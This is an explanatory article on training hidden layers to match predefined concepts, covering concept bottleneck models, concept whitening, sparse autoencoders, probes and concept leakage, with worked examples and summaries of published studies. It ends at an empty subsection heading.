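# Training hidden layers to match predefined concepts, and monitoring training with sparse autoencoders

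## What are hidden activations, concepts and sparse autoencoders?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Nobody specifies what the numbers inside the network should mean. Interpretability research tries to work that out, mostly by decoding networks that have already been trained. Two approaches start earlier. In concept supervision, people choose a set of properties before training, label data with them, and train part of the network's internal activity to match the labels. In the second approach, researchers apply a decoding tool called a sparse autoencoder to a network at several points during training to see whether it is learning what they intended.

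### Layers, activations and training

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results and usually passes the sums through a non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and the vector that one of them computes for a given input is a hidden activation. Each entry in the vector is the output of one neuron. A hidden activation with 512 entries is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and researchers usually describe the information in it as directions in that space.

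Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, work on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back. Suppose the stream at some position holds (1, 0). The layer's attention part, which brings in information from other positions, adds (0.5, 1), and its feed-forward part adds (0, −0.5). The next layer then receives (1.5, 0.5). At any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added, so it is a convenient place to look for what the model has computed so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates have no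 special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give a model that behaves identically.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11. Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights in small steps. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and outputs w times its input. If the input is 1 and the right answer is 3, then w = 1 gives a squared error of 4. The slope of the error with respect to w is −4, so increasing w reduces the error. A step of 0.1 times the size of the slope raises w to 1.4 and lowers the error to 2.56. Training a large model repeats this for billions of weights at once, over many batches of examples.

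Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. If a researcher feeds the same sentence to two checkpoints, the difference between their hidden activations shows what the training in between changed for that sentence. Interpreting that change is harder because the ordinary loss scores only outputs, so any arrangement of hidden activations that gives the same outputs gets the same score.

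### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Decoding a hidden layer by recording what each neuron responds to often fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older vision model, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

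The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction, and the hidden activation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its property is present. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, reading along one also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active. This interference is rare when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

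In the smallest case, two features share one number. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), sets the number to the first feature minus the second. A positive value then means the first feature is present, a negative value means the second is, and the scheme fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each feature appears independently in one input out of twenty, both appear together in one out of four hundred. If each missed feature counts as one unit of error, sharing the number gives an average error of 0.005 per input, while using it only for the first feature gives 0.05. Sharing has the lower error whenever each feature appears in fewer than half of the inputs.

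Small trained networks do find such arrangements. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The networks were tiny and the data synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear which results carry over to real networks. If large models also store features this way, their neurons would be polysemantic, because each neuron would partly align with many feature directions and respond to all of them.

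A neuron can respond to several features even when those features don't overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees makes every neuron respond to both features, although the directions remain perpendicular. Nobody has measured how much overlap and rotation each contribute in trained models.

Bricken and colleagues at first hoped to remove superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. A small example with one on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, each followed by a different next token, shows why. If the neuron fires in just one situation, the lowest achievable loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the lowest loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the ambiguous neuron. Sparsity alone therefore does not give each neuron a single meaning, and anyone who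 wants to train a network that people can read has to supply the meanings or find them afterwards.

### Concepts and concept supervision

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a variable paired with a description. The variable is something the model computes with, such as an activation or a direction, and people can modify it to change the output. The description is something people can check, and in this paper it consists of a short label, a one-sentence definition and a set of characteristic words. Concepts range from broad themes (politics) to narrow topics (ranked-choice ballot counting) and matters of style such as sarcasm. A person with suitable expertise must be able to tell whether a concept is present in a piece of text.

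A predefined concept is one whose description exists before training. To attach a variable to it, developers add a term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + weight × concept loss

The task loss is the ordinary training loss. The concept loss measures the gap between chosen hidden activations and the concept labels, and the weight sets how much that gap counts toward the total loss. Using many concepts or several kinds of constraint adds more terms, each with its own weight, and developers may change the weights during training.

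A network might sort customer messages into departments. Its designers assign one hidden unit to "asks for a refund" and another to "written in French". An English message asking for a refund has the labels 1 and 0. At some point in training, the units output 0.7 and 0.4 for this message, and the network gives the correct department a probability of 0.6. With squared error, the concept loss is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.25, and the task loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. A change to the weights might then bring the units to 0.9 and 0.1 but lower the probability of the correct department to 0.55.

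| | Concept loss | Task loss | Total, weight 2 | Total, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.54 |
| After the change | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The change lowers the total loss when the weight is 2 and raises it when the weight is 0.1. These invented numbers show a conflict between the two terms. Often the terms don't conflict, because a unit that detects refund requests also helps sort messages.

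### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small second network that researchers train on the hidden activations of the model under study, whose own weights they leave unchanged. The SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the usual form, with x for the activation:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

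The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix E detects one feature, and f is the sparse code, a long list of mostly zeros. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. The loss adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty on the size of the code, and λ sets the balance between them. A common alternative replaces the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. An SAE feature is one learned direction together with how strongly it is active on an input.

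For example, suppose an SAE has three features for two-dimensional activations. Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The same vectors serve as detectors, and both offsets are zero. For the activation (−1, 1.73), multiplying by each detector gives about −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, so the code is (0, 2, 0). The reconstruction is 2 × (−0.5, 0.87), which restores the activation up to rounding with a single feature.

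With λ = 0.1, the loss here is 0.2, all of it from the penalty. A code of (0, 1.95, 0) would have a slightly lower loss, 0.1975, because the penalty falls by more than the reconstruction error rises. The penalty therefore biases the code's values downward, which Shi and colleagues describe as one reason researchers moved to other designs, including the top-k rule.

Two active features are harder to recover. If the first is present at strength 1 and the second at strength 2, the activation is (0, 1.73) and the scores are 0, 1.5 and −1.5. The code becomes (0, 1.5, 0), which misses the first feature and underestimates the second, with a squared error of 0.75. A more elaborate search could have found the correct code, (1, 2, 0). Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder partly because they were concerned that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot read.

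Their own SAEs were much larger. They collected 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with a hidden layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. They studied one with 4,096 features most closely. Researchers choose the dictionary size, since nobody knows how many features a model has. To interpret a feature, they look at the inputs that activate it, write a description, and check whether changing the feature shifts the model's output in a way that fits the description. One later variant, the crosscoder, is an SAE trained on several models or checkpoints at once so that the models or checkpoints share one set of features. Researchers disagree about how closely any of these features match what a model computes with.

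The two approaches produce a concept's description and its variable in opposite orders. Supervision starts with the description and trains a variable to match it, which requires labelled data and covers only the properties that somebody thought to list. An SAE first finds a direction in the activations, which serves as the variable, and people describe it afterwards. It can find properties that nobody listed, but a direction may not correspond to an idea people recognise, and a property they care about may not get its own direction.

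### Present and used

A linear probe is a simpler tool. It is a classifier that researchers train to read one named property from the hidden activations of an existing model. It multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned number, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. It needs labels, as concept supervision does, but it leaves the model unchanged, like a sparse autoencoder.

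A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. Madsen and colleagues stress that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model ignores the property entirely. For example, Shi and colleagues cite a result that a linear readout of suitable one-layer networks with random weights can recover, for every pair of sparse input features, whether both are present. These networks are untrained, so nothing in them could have come to depend on the answer.

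A failed probe also doesn't prove that the activations lack the concept. In the earlier example of two features sharing one number, the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it.

Researchers can test whether a model uses part of a hidden activation by deleting that part and seeing how the output changes. Shi and colleagues review experiments on Pythia, a family of open language models, in which single neurons detected French text. Deleting one of these neurons raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million weights but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, so a neuron's ability to detect French was poor evidence of how much the larger model relied on it.

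Researchers can also steer a model, which means changing its output by adding a concept's direction to the hidden activations or removing it. If the direction for French text were (1, 0), adding three times that direction to the activation (−1, 1.73) would give (2, 1.73), and researchers would check whether the output contained more French. A consistent effect is evidence that later layers respond to the direction, but it doesn't show everything the direction represents.

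This test applies to both concept units and SAE features. A concept unit can match its labels on every example while the rest of the network bypasses it, and an SAE feature can have an accurate description but no effect on the output. Using this test, we can ask whether people can fix the meaning of hidden activations in advance and whether they can watch a network's learning as it happens.

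## How does a concept bottleneck make a network predict through named concepts?

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concept units between a network's input and its prediction. One part of the network computes concept values from the input, and another part computes the prediction from those values alone. If the concept units were just a few labelled neurons in an ordinary hidden layer, information could bypass them through the unlabelled neurons.

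Researchers were already building such models for face recognition and animal identification in 2009, but networks trained directly from input to answer soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) introduced the modern version, a simple way to convert an existing network design. The method resizes one hidden layer to have one neuron per concept, then adds a concept loss that trains each neuron to match its label.

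### Independent, sequential and joint training

Call the part of the network that computes concepts g and the part that computes the answer f. For an input x:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Each training example needs an input, its concept labels c and the right answer y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting g and f to such data.

- **Independent training** fits g to predict the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict the answer from the true labels. In use, f receives g's imperfect predictions, which it never had to handle during training.
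- **Sequential training** fits g first and then fits f to g's outputs. This lets f adapt to the concepts that g predicts badly, but correct concept values may then look unusual to f.
- **Joint training** fits both parts at once, on the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. The concept units can move away from their labels where that improves the answer, so this method gives up some of the fixed meaning. With λ near zero the result is an ordinary network.

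### Knee X-rays and birds

The first test used 36,369 knee X-ray records from 4,172 patients. The network had to grade arthritis severity from 0 to 3. Its ten concepts were signs such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, which radiologists had scored for each image. The second test used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

| | X-rays: root-mean-square error in grade | Birds: share misidentified |
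|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on X-rays. On birds, it lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points, with the smallest drop under joint training. The concept units were more accurate than linear probes on the ordinary network, getting about 3% of the bird attributes wrong compared with 9% for the probes.

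Koh and colleagues first had to revise both sets of labels. Crowdworkers without birding expertise had labeled the bird attributes, and they disagreed about, for example, whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. The researchers therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. For the X-rays, they dropped 8 of 18 clinical signs because almost no image showed them. The network couldn't learn those signs from so few positive examples, and including them made the grading worse. The choice of concepts is therefore limited by the available examples as well as by what experts can name.

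On X-rays, a sequential bottleneck with about a quarter of the training data matched the ordinary network with all of it. Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified linear case to see when this might happen. As the number of examples grows, the excess error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where k is the number of concepts, d the number of input dimensions, and σ_Y² and σ_C² the noise in the answers and in the concept labels. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions, answer noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the bound is 0.11/1.1, or one tenth. If the concept labels are as noisy as the answers, it rises to about one half. A few clean concepts help most, which fits the X-rays better than the birds.

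A concept bottleneck can also make a model rely less on misleading cues. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% for the joint bottleneck. The background is less useful for predicting an attribute such as a black wing, because that attribute occurs in many species and therefore on many backgrounds.

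### Correcting a concept by hand

Because f uses only the concept values, a person can overwrite one and recompute the answer. Suppose the output layer scores two species like this:

score A = 3 × red head + 1 × black wings

score B = 1 × black wings + 1 × long beak

For a badly lit photograph of species A, the units output 0.2 for red head, 0.9 for black wings and 0.8 for long beak. Species A scores 1.5 and species B scores 1.7. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities of 45% for A and 55% for B, so the model picks B. A birdwatcher who can see the red head sets that unit to 1. This raises A's score by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 to 3.9 and leaves B's at 1.7, so the probability of A becomes 90%. Correcting the black-wings unit would not have changed the probabilities, because that unit adds the same amount to both scores.

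In a sequential or joint model, the same correction can overshoot. If the red-head unit rarely goes above 0.5 even on red-headed birds, the output layer may learn a weight of 6 to compensate. Correcting the unit to 1 then adds 6 to the output, whereas its values in training rarely added more than 3.

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded labels. On X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were corrected, the independent bottleneck did best, as expected, since it was trained on true labels, although it did slightly worse than the other two without corrections. A joint model with λ at 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true values, because its units no longer quite matched the concepts they were named after. Replacing the three-layer f with a single linear layer also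 made corrections less effective, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

On birds, corrections helped substantially once the simulated expert had supplied several groups of attributes, such as all those describing wing colour. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these results are optimistic. The corrected values were the majority labels for the true species, which assumes that the expert makes no mistakes and that all birds of a species have the same attributes. A radiologist working with such a model might do better than either alone, but showing that would take a study with real radiologists.

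### Concept whitening

A bottleneck discards everything that its concepts miss. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, kept the whole hidden layer and turned it so that some of its axes matched named concepts. Their module replaces a normalisation step inside an image network and transforms each hidden activation z as follows:

z′ = Qᵀ W (z − μ)

Subtracting the average activation μ centres the data. The matrix W then whitens it, making the coordinates uncorrelated, each with a variance of one. The data stays white under any rotation Q, so Chen and colleagues chose the one that gives examples of each concept the highest average value on that concept's own axis.

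For example, suppose that after whitening, the layer's activations average (0.6, 0.8) for pictures of airplanes and (−0.8, 0.6) for pictures of beds. Rotating the axes so that the first points along (0.6, 0.8) and the second along (−0.8, 0.6) changes these averages to (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each concept now has its own axis, and the rotation loses no information.

The concept examples came from a separate collection of photographs, cropped to show one labelled object each, so the main dataset needed no concept labels. Most training updates improved scene recognition with Q fixed. After every 20 batches, the procedure updated only Q, so the concept labels determined the axes without directly retraining the layers below them.

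Chen and colleagues added the module to four pretrained networks and trained each for one more pass over the data. Their accuracy at recognising 365 kinds of scene changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points. In a network with seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between activations for different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05, where zero means perpendicular. Adding an ordinary concept loss without whitening left the similarity at about 0.74. A layer can thus learn to distinguish concepts while still storing them in overlapping directions.

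An axis named after a concept may represent something simpler than that concept. In the second layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, and it picked out airplanes only in a much later layer. The network can also use all the unnamed axes to make its prediction. Chen and colleagues tested whether it used a named axis by shuffling the values along that axis across images and measuring how much the loss grew. The airplane axis mattered for recognising airfields but hardly at all for bedrooms. They also warn that forcing all the axes to be uncorrelated with each other may be too strict for concepts that occur together, like airplanes and sky.

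### Labels from other models

Labelling every training image for every concept takes a lot of work. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used two existing models instead. They prompted the language model GPT-3 to list the features, surroundings and broader categories of each class, then removed long phrases, near-duplicates and anything too similar to a class name. They used CLIP, a model that assigns similar vectors to an image and a matching caption, to score every image against every remaining concept.

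Oikarinen and colleagues used these scores in place of human labels. They trained a linear layer on top of an unchanged image network to reproduce each concept's pattern of scores across the images. To measure agreement, they standardised both patterns, cubed every value and took the cosine similarity. Cubing turns a 3 into 27 but leaves a 1 unchanged, so the images that match a concept most strongly dominate the result. They discarded units that agreed poorly with their scores on held-out images, and limited the output layer to between 25 and 35 non-zero weights per class.

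On ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, the resulting model used 4,505 concepts and reached 72.0% accuracy. The ordinary network reached 76.1%, or 74.4% with an equally sparse output layer, so sparsity accounted for 1.7 of the 4.1 points lost. Correcting a concept could fix a prediction here too. The model had labelled a picture of a strainer as a poke bonnet, and setting its "a hat" unit to zero gave the right answer. Oikarinen and colleagues also edited ten output weights by hand, which corrected 38 predictions on the validation images but made 17 correct ones wrong. They still recommend human labels in fields such as medicine, where CLIP may be weak.

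This recipe made concept lists cheap to produce. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) reports a cost of about 20 cents per class for 500 candidate sentences from GPT-3. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses the same style of prompt. For a dataset of 100 image classes, it kept about 17 of the 26 concepts generated per class.

A language model can label concepts wrongly, so Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate how uncertain each label is and account for that in training. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, consider choosing a good concept set an open problem, and use no fixed list. Instead, one model describes the image in words, a classifier predicts from the description alone, and the concepts come from analysing that classifier afterwards.

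### Bottlenecks in language models

Text has no short list of visible parts to name, and researchers applied concept bottlenecks to language models later than to image networks. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built CB-LLMs, with versions for classifying and for generating text. In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) inserted concepts into the middle of an existing model. The newest of these designs, from Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) in *Gated Concept Adapters*, learns its units before they are named. All three groups tested their methods on AG News, a dataset of news items in four topics.

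| | Where the concept units are | Where the concepts come from | AG News accuracy, ordinary model → concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM (classification) | One layer after the language model | Names from ChatGPT, scores from a text-similarity model | 95.1% → 94.5% |
| Concept Layers | Between the fifth and sixth of six layers | Wikipedia category names, placed by the model's own activations | 91.6% → 91.9% |
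| Gated Concept Adapters | Readouts from several layers | No concept labels; names added after training | 94.8% → 94.4% |

The costs are small, but AG News is an easy test with only four answers, and the starting models differ.

#### CB-LLM

For classification, Sun and colleagues had ChatGPT propose between 208 and 476 concepts for each of four datasets. They used a model that turns texts into vectors to score how similar each concept was to each training text. They trained the classifier's language model and concept layer on these scores, then trained a sparse linear layer to predict the class from the concept units.

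With the raw scores, accuracy was between about 1 and 5 percentage points below that of an ordinary fine-tuned model. A correction step narrowed the gap to within 0.6 points, and on two datasets the concept model was slightly more accurate. ChatGPT had proposed the concepts class by class, so Sun and colleagues used each text's correct label to set a concept's score to zero whenever the text belonged to a different class. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, a positive review that complains about prices gets an "overpriced" score of zero. The target for that unit then partly encodes whether the review is positive or negative. This is an example of leakage, in which a concept unit carries information beyond the concept it is named for.

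People nevertheless found the units fairly easy to recognise. Crowdworkers rated how well each unit's name fitted the texts that activated it most, giving an average of 4.1 out of 5. A baseline in which a language model labelled 1,000 texts per dataset scored 2.8. Sun and colleagues also deleted the "overpriced" unit from their model of Yelp reviews, which changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews complained about prices.

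Generating text is harder, because no short list of concepts contains everything needed to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore put an unlabelled layer beside the concept units in Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and let the output layer use both. This can make the concept units irrelevant, because the unlabelled layer can carry the same information. To prevent this, they trained a classifier to detect the concepts in the unlabelled layer, while training that layer to stop the classifier from detecting them.

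The concepts in this experiment were the classes of each dataset, such as the four news topics. Setting the unit for one topic to a high value and the others to zero produced text on that topic 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the opposing classifier. On the dataset of Wikipedia categories, the figures were 76% with the classifier and 21% without it. The units also predicted the class of a text about as accurately as an ordinary fine-tuned model.

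The effect on fluency is less clear. Sun and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is low when another language model can predict the text well, and considered the results similar to the ordinary model's. For Yelp reviews, though, perplexity rose from 6.6 to 13.0. Guiding text with a handful of topic units also falls far short of letting people trace every word to concepts. Steerling-8B, a later language model with tens of thousands of predefined concepts built into its pretraining, aims for something closer to that.

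#### Concept Layers

Bidusa and Markovitch get a direction for each concept without training any concept units. They run the concept's name through the first layers of the model and scale the resulting activation to length one. These directions form the rows of a matrix M. Multiplying a hidden activation l by M gives the concept values, and multiplying those values by the pseudo-inverse of M turns them back into an activation for the remaining layers.

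Suppose the only concept direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (2, 1). The concept value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the later layers receive 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). This removes the part of the activation at right angles to the concept direction. To halve the concept's strength, a user changes its value from 2 to 1, and the later layers receive (0.6, 0.8).

Bidusa and Markovitch tested a small text encoder with 384-dimensional activations. They searched Wikipedia's category tree for 100 concepts that varied a lot across sample texts, then retrained only the later layers, keeping their activations close to the original model's. Accuracy on three datasets stayed within half a percentage point of the original. When they reused a classifier trained on the original model, accuracy on Yelp reviews fell by 1 to 3 points.

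These results show that 100 directions keep enough information for the task, but they give little evidence that the names fit, because shuffling the names would not change the model's outputs. The list for Yelp reviews includes plausible entries such as "Nightlife" and "Cuisine" but also "Potato museums", and Bidusa and Markovitch did not ask people to judge the list. In a short demonstration, they weakened the "Economy" concept and showed a few reviews with price complaints whose predicted sentiment changed from negative to positive, but they did not report how often this worked.

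#### Gated Concept Adapters

Ranjbar and colleagues attach a small module to each of several layers of a language model. The module converts the activation at each token into a short list of values and multiplies each value by a learned gate between zero and one. The system pools these values over the text, and the final classifier receives only the pooled values. The language model's layers still pass full activations to one another, so the bottleneck constrains only the last step of the computation.

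Nobody supplies concept labels. Extra loss terms favour units that are active on few inputs and don't duplicate one another. After training, two language models each propose a name for each unit from the text that activates it, and a third chooses between the two names. The concepts are not predefined, because the units are learned before they are named, as with a sparse autoencoder. Ranjbar and colleagues found that some of the names were too broad or misleading.

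How much performance fell depended on the task. For detecting toxic comments, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is at most 1, fell from 0.716 to 0.708. For labelling text with 28 emotions, the average F1 fell from 0.523 to 0.459, with the largest losses on rare emotions. The average recovered to 0.509 when Ranjbar and colleagues started from a model already trained on the task, froze it and trained only the added parts. When the model had to fill in a missing verb from the full vocabulary, the correct word was among its top five guesses 76% of the time, compared with 81% for a matched model without concepts.

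To check that the classifier relied on the units, Ranjbar and colleagues deleted the ten units that most supported each correct emotion. The probability of that emotion fell by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.001 when they deleted random units. It fell even more, by 0.37, in a control with the same modules but without the extra loss terms, so a unit can strongly affect the output without representing a clean concept. On AG News, by contrast, the gap between targeted and random deletion was 0.40 with the extra terms and 0.05 without them. CB-LLM had a gap of 0.31 on the same data, but its units matched single topics more closely, as expected, since ChatGPT had proposed its concepts topic by topic.

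## Do the supervised units carry only the concepts they are named for?

Deleting a concept unit tests whether the output depends on it, but not whether the unit's name covers everything the output takes from it. Suppose a newspaper trains a network to send articles to the right desk, and one unit has the label "sports". The unit outputs 0.71 for match reports, 0.79 for articles about club finances and 0.1 for everything else. Anyone using a threshold of 0.5 reads both 0.71 and 0.79 as "present". A later layer can still use the difference:

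finance score = 100 × (sports unit − 0.75)

The score is −4 for match reports and +4 for club finances, which a sigmoid converts to probabilities of 2% and 98%. The later layer has recovered a distinction that isn't part of the label "sports", so this is leakage.

A named unit can predict its label and affect the output without being fully described by that label. The sports unit predicts its label perfectly, and lowering it from 0.79 to 0.1 stops an article from going to the finance desk. But its label doesn't fully describe it, so even an accurate correction can cause an error. If an editor confirms that a match report is about sports by setting the unit to 1, the finance score rises to 25 and the report goes to the wrong desk.

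### Why training produces leakage

Joint training can produce such gaps because they barely raise the concept loss. If that loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and the unit outputs 0.75 for both kinds of sports article, its average loss on them is 0.2877. With outputs of 0.71 and 0.79, the average is 0.2891, only 0.0014 higher. If the two kinds are equally common, the gap lowers the task loss on them from 0.69 to 0.02. The concept weight would have to exceed about 470 before the gap increased the total loss. A large weight also pushes both outputs towards 1, but a later layer can amplify whatever difference remains.

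In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested whether a supervised unit carries more than its named concept. They shrank the knee X-ray bottleneck to a single clinical sign, for each of the ten signs in turn, and compared the model's predictions with predictions made from the sign's true value.

| | Error in grade, one sign | Error in grade, all ten signs |
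|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values of the signs | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

One sign is not enough to grade a knee well, as the errors in grades predicted from the true values show. But the jointly trained models came close to the ordinary network's error of 0.44, so their single unit must have carried much more than the sign.

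The other two methods show no sign of leakage in this test, but sequential training can leak in others. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained two units, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. They then trained a second network to tell from the two outputs whether a digit was odd or even. Both labels were always zero, so they held no information about the answer. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%.

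A concept probability, such as the probability that an image is a 4, depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it also varies among the other digits and carries some information about their shape. The "is a 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation in the images, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

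A bottleneck model can be accurate even when its concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of images with random planes and used the side on which each image fell as a concept label. With 100 of these concepts, the continuous outputs gave 92% accuracy at classifying images as odd or even, compared with 78% for the yes-or-no labels. High accuracy through a bottleneck is therefore weak evidence that its concepts matter for the task.

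### Does a unit respond to the right part of the input?

A unit can also predict its label from the wrong evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects an output. Their "wing pattern" units responded to the whole bird, and their "leg colour" units did not respond specifically to the leg. Independently trained models had the same problem, so joint training can't be the only cause. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that models could predict a bird part, such as a short bill, without visual input from that part.

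The labels are a likely reason that supervised units carry more than their named concepts. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so a network can predict them correctly by recognising the species from any visible part. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found very similar saliency maps for all the concepts in chest X-rays, where the labels were also assigned by class.

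Because saliency maps can mislead, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tests how a unit's output changes when the input changes. One test searches for the change outside the relevant region that most affects the output. Another compares real examples that share the same value of the concept, and a third masks a region belonging to a different concept. The output of a unit that carries only its named concept should barely change in any of these tests. Many models failed, even on data where the irrelevant features offered no useful shortcut.

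Raman and colleagues treat predicting a concept from the wrong part of the image as a separate fault from leakage. A unit may predict wing colour from the wing and still leak the species through its exact value. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) uses concepts that pair a body part with an attribute, and aims to predict each one from the relevant region.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare the information in a unit with the information in its true label. Mutual information, I(a, b), is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Entropy, H(b), is the total uncertainty about b. For a unit with output ĉ, true label c and final answer y, the concepts-task leakage score is

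CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)) / H(y))

Suppose half of the newspaper's articles are about sports, half of those are about club finances, and the model must predict whether an article belongs on the finance desk. The true sports label supplies 38% of the information needed, and the sports unit supplies all of it, so the unit's CTL is 0.62. A companion score, interconcept leakage (ICL), makes the same comparison for information about other concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also uses information theory to measure leakage.

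A model can have high ordinary accuracy despite severe leakage. On images of simple 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two joint models that both predicted the concepts and the answer almost perfectly. When they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model kept its accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points. CTL and ICL were both higher for the model that lost accuracy. Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

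But a low score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.002 for an energy-based design, from one training run each. The energy-based design scores lower because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Intended effect | Main cost |
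|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no concept values | Later layers receive only 0 or 1 | Discards the unit's uncertainty and everything the list omits |
| Independent training | Later layers learn from true labels, so they don't learn to use small gaps | Low accuracy when the list is incomplete |
| Side channel | Unlabelled units carry what the concepts miss | The prediction can bypass the concepts |
| Concept embeddings | Each concept gets a vector with room for more detail | The vectors leak by design |
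| Penalties | Training removes extra or overlapping information | Can remove information the task needs |

#### Yes-or-no values and independent training

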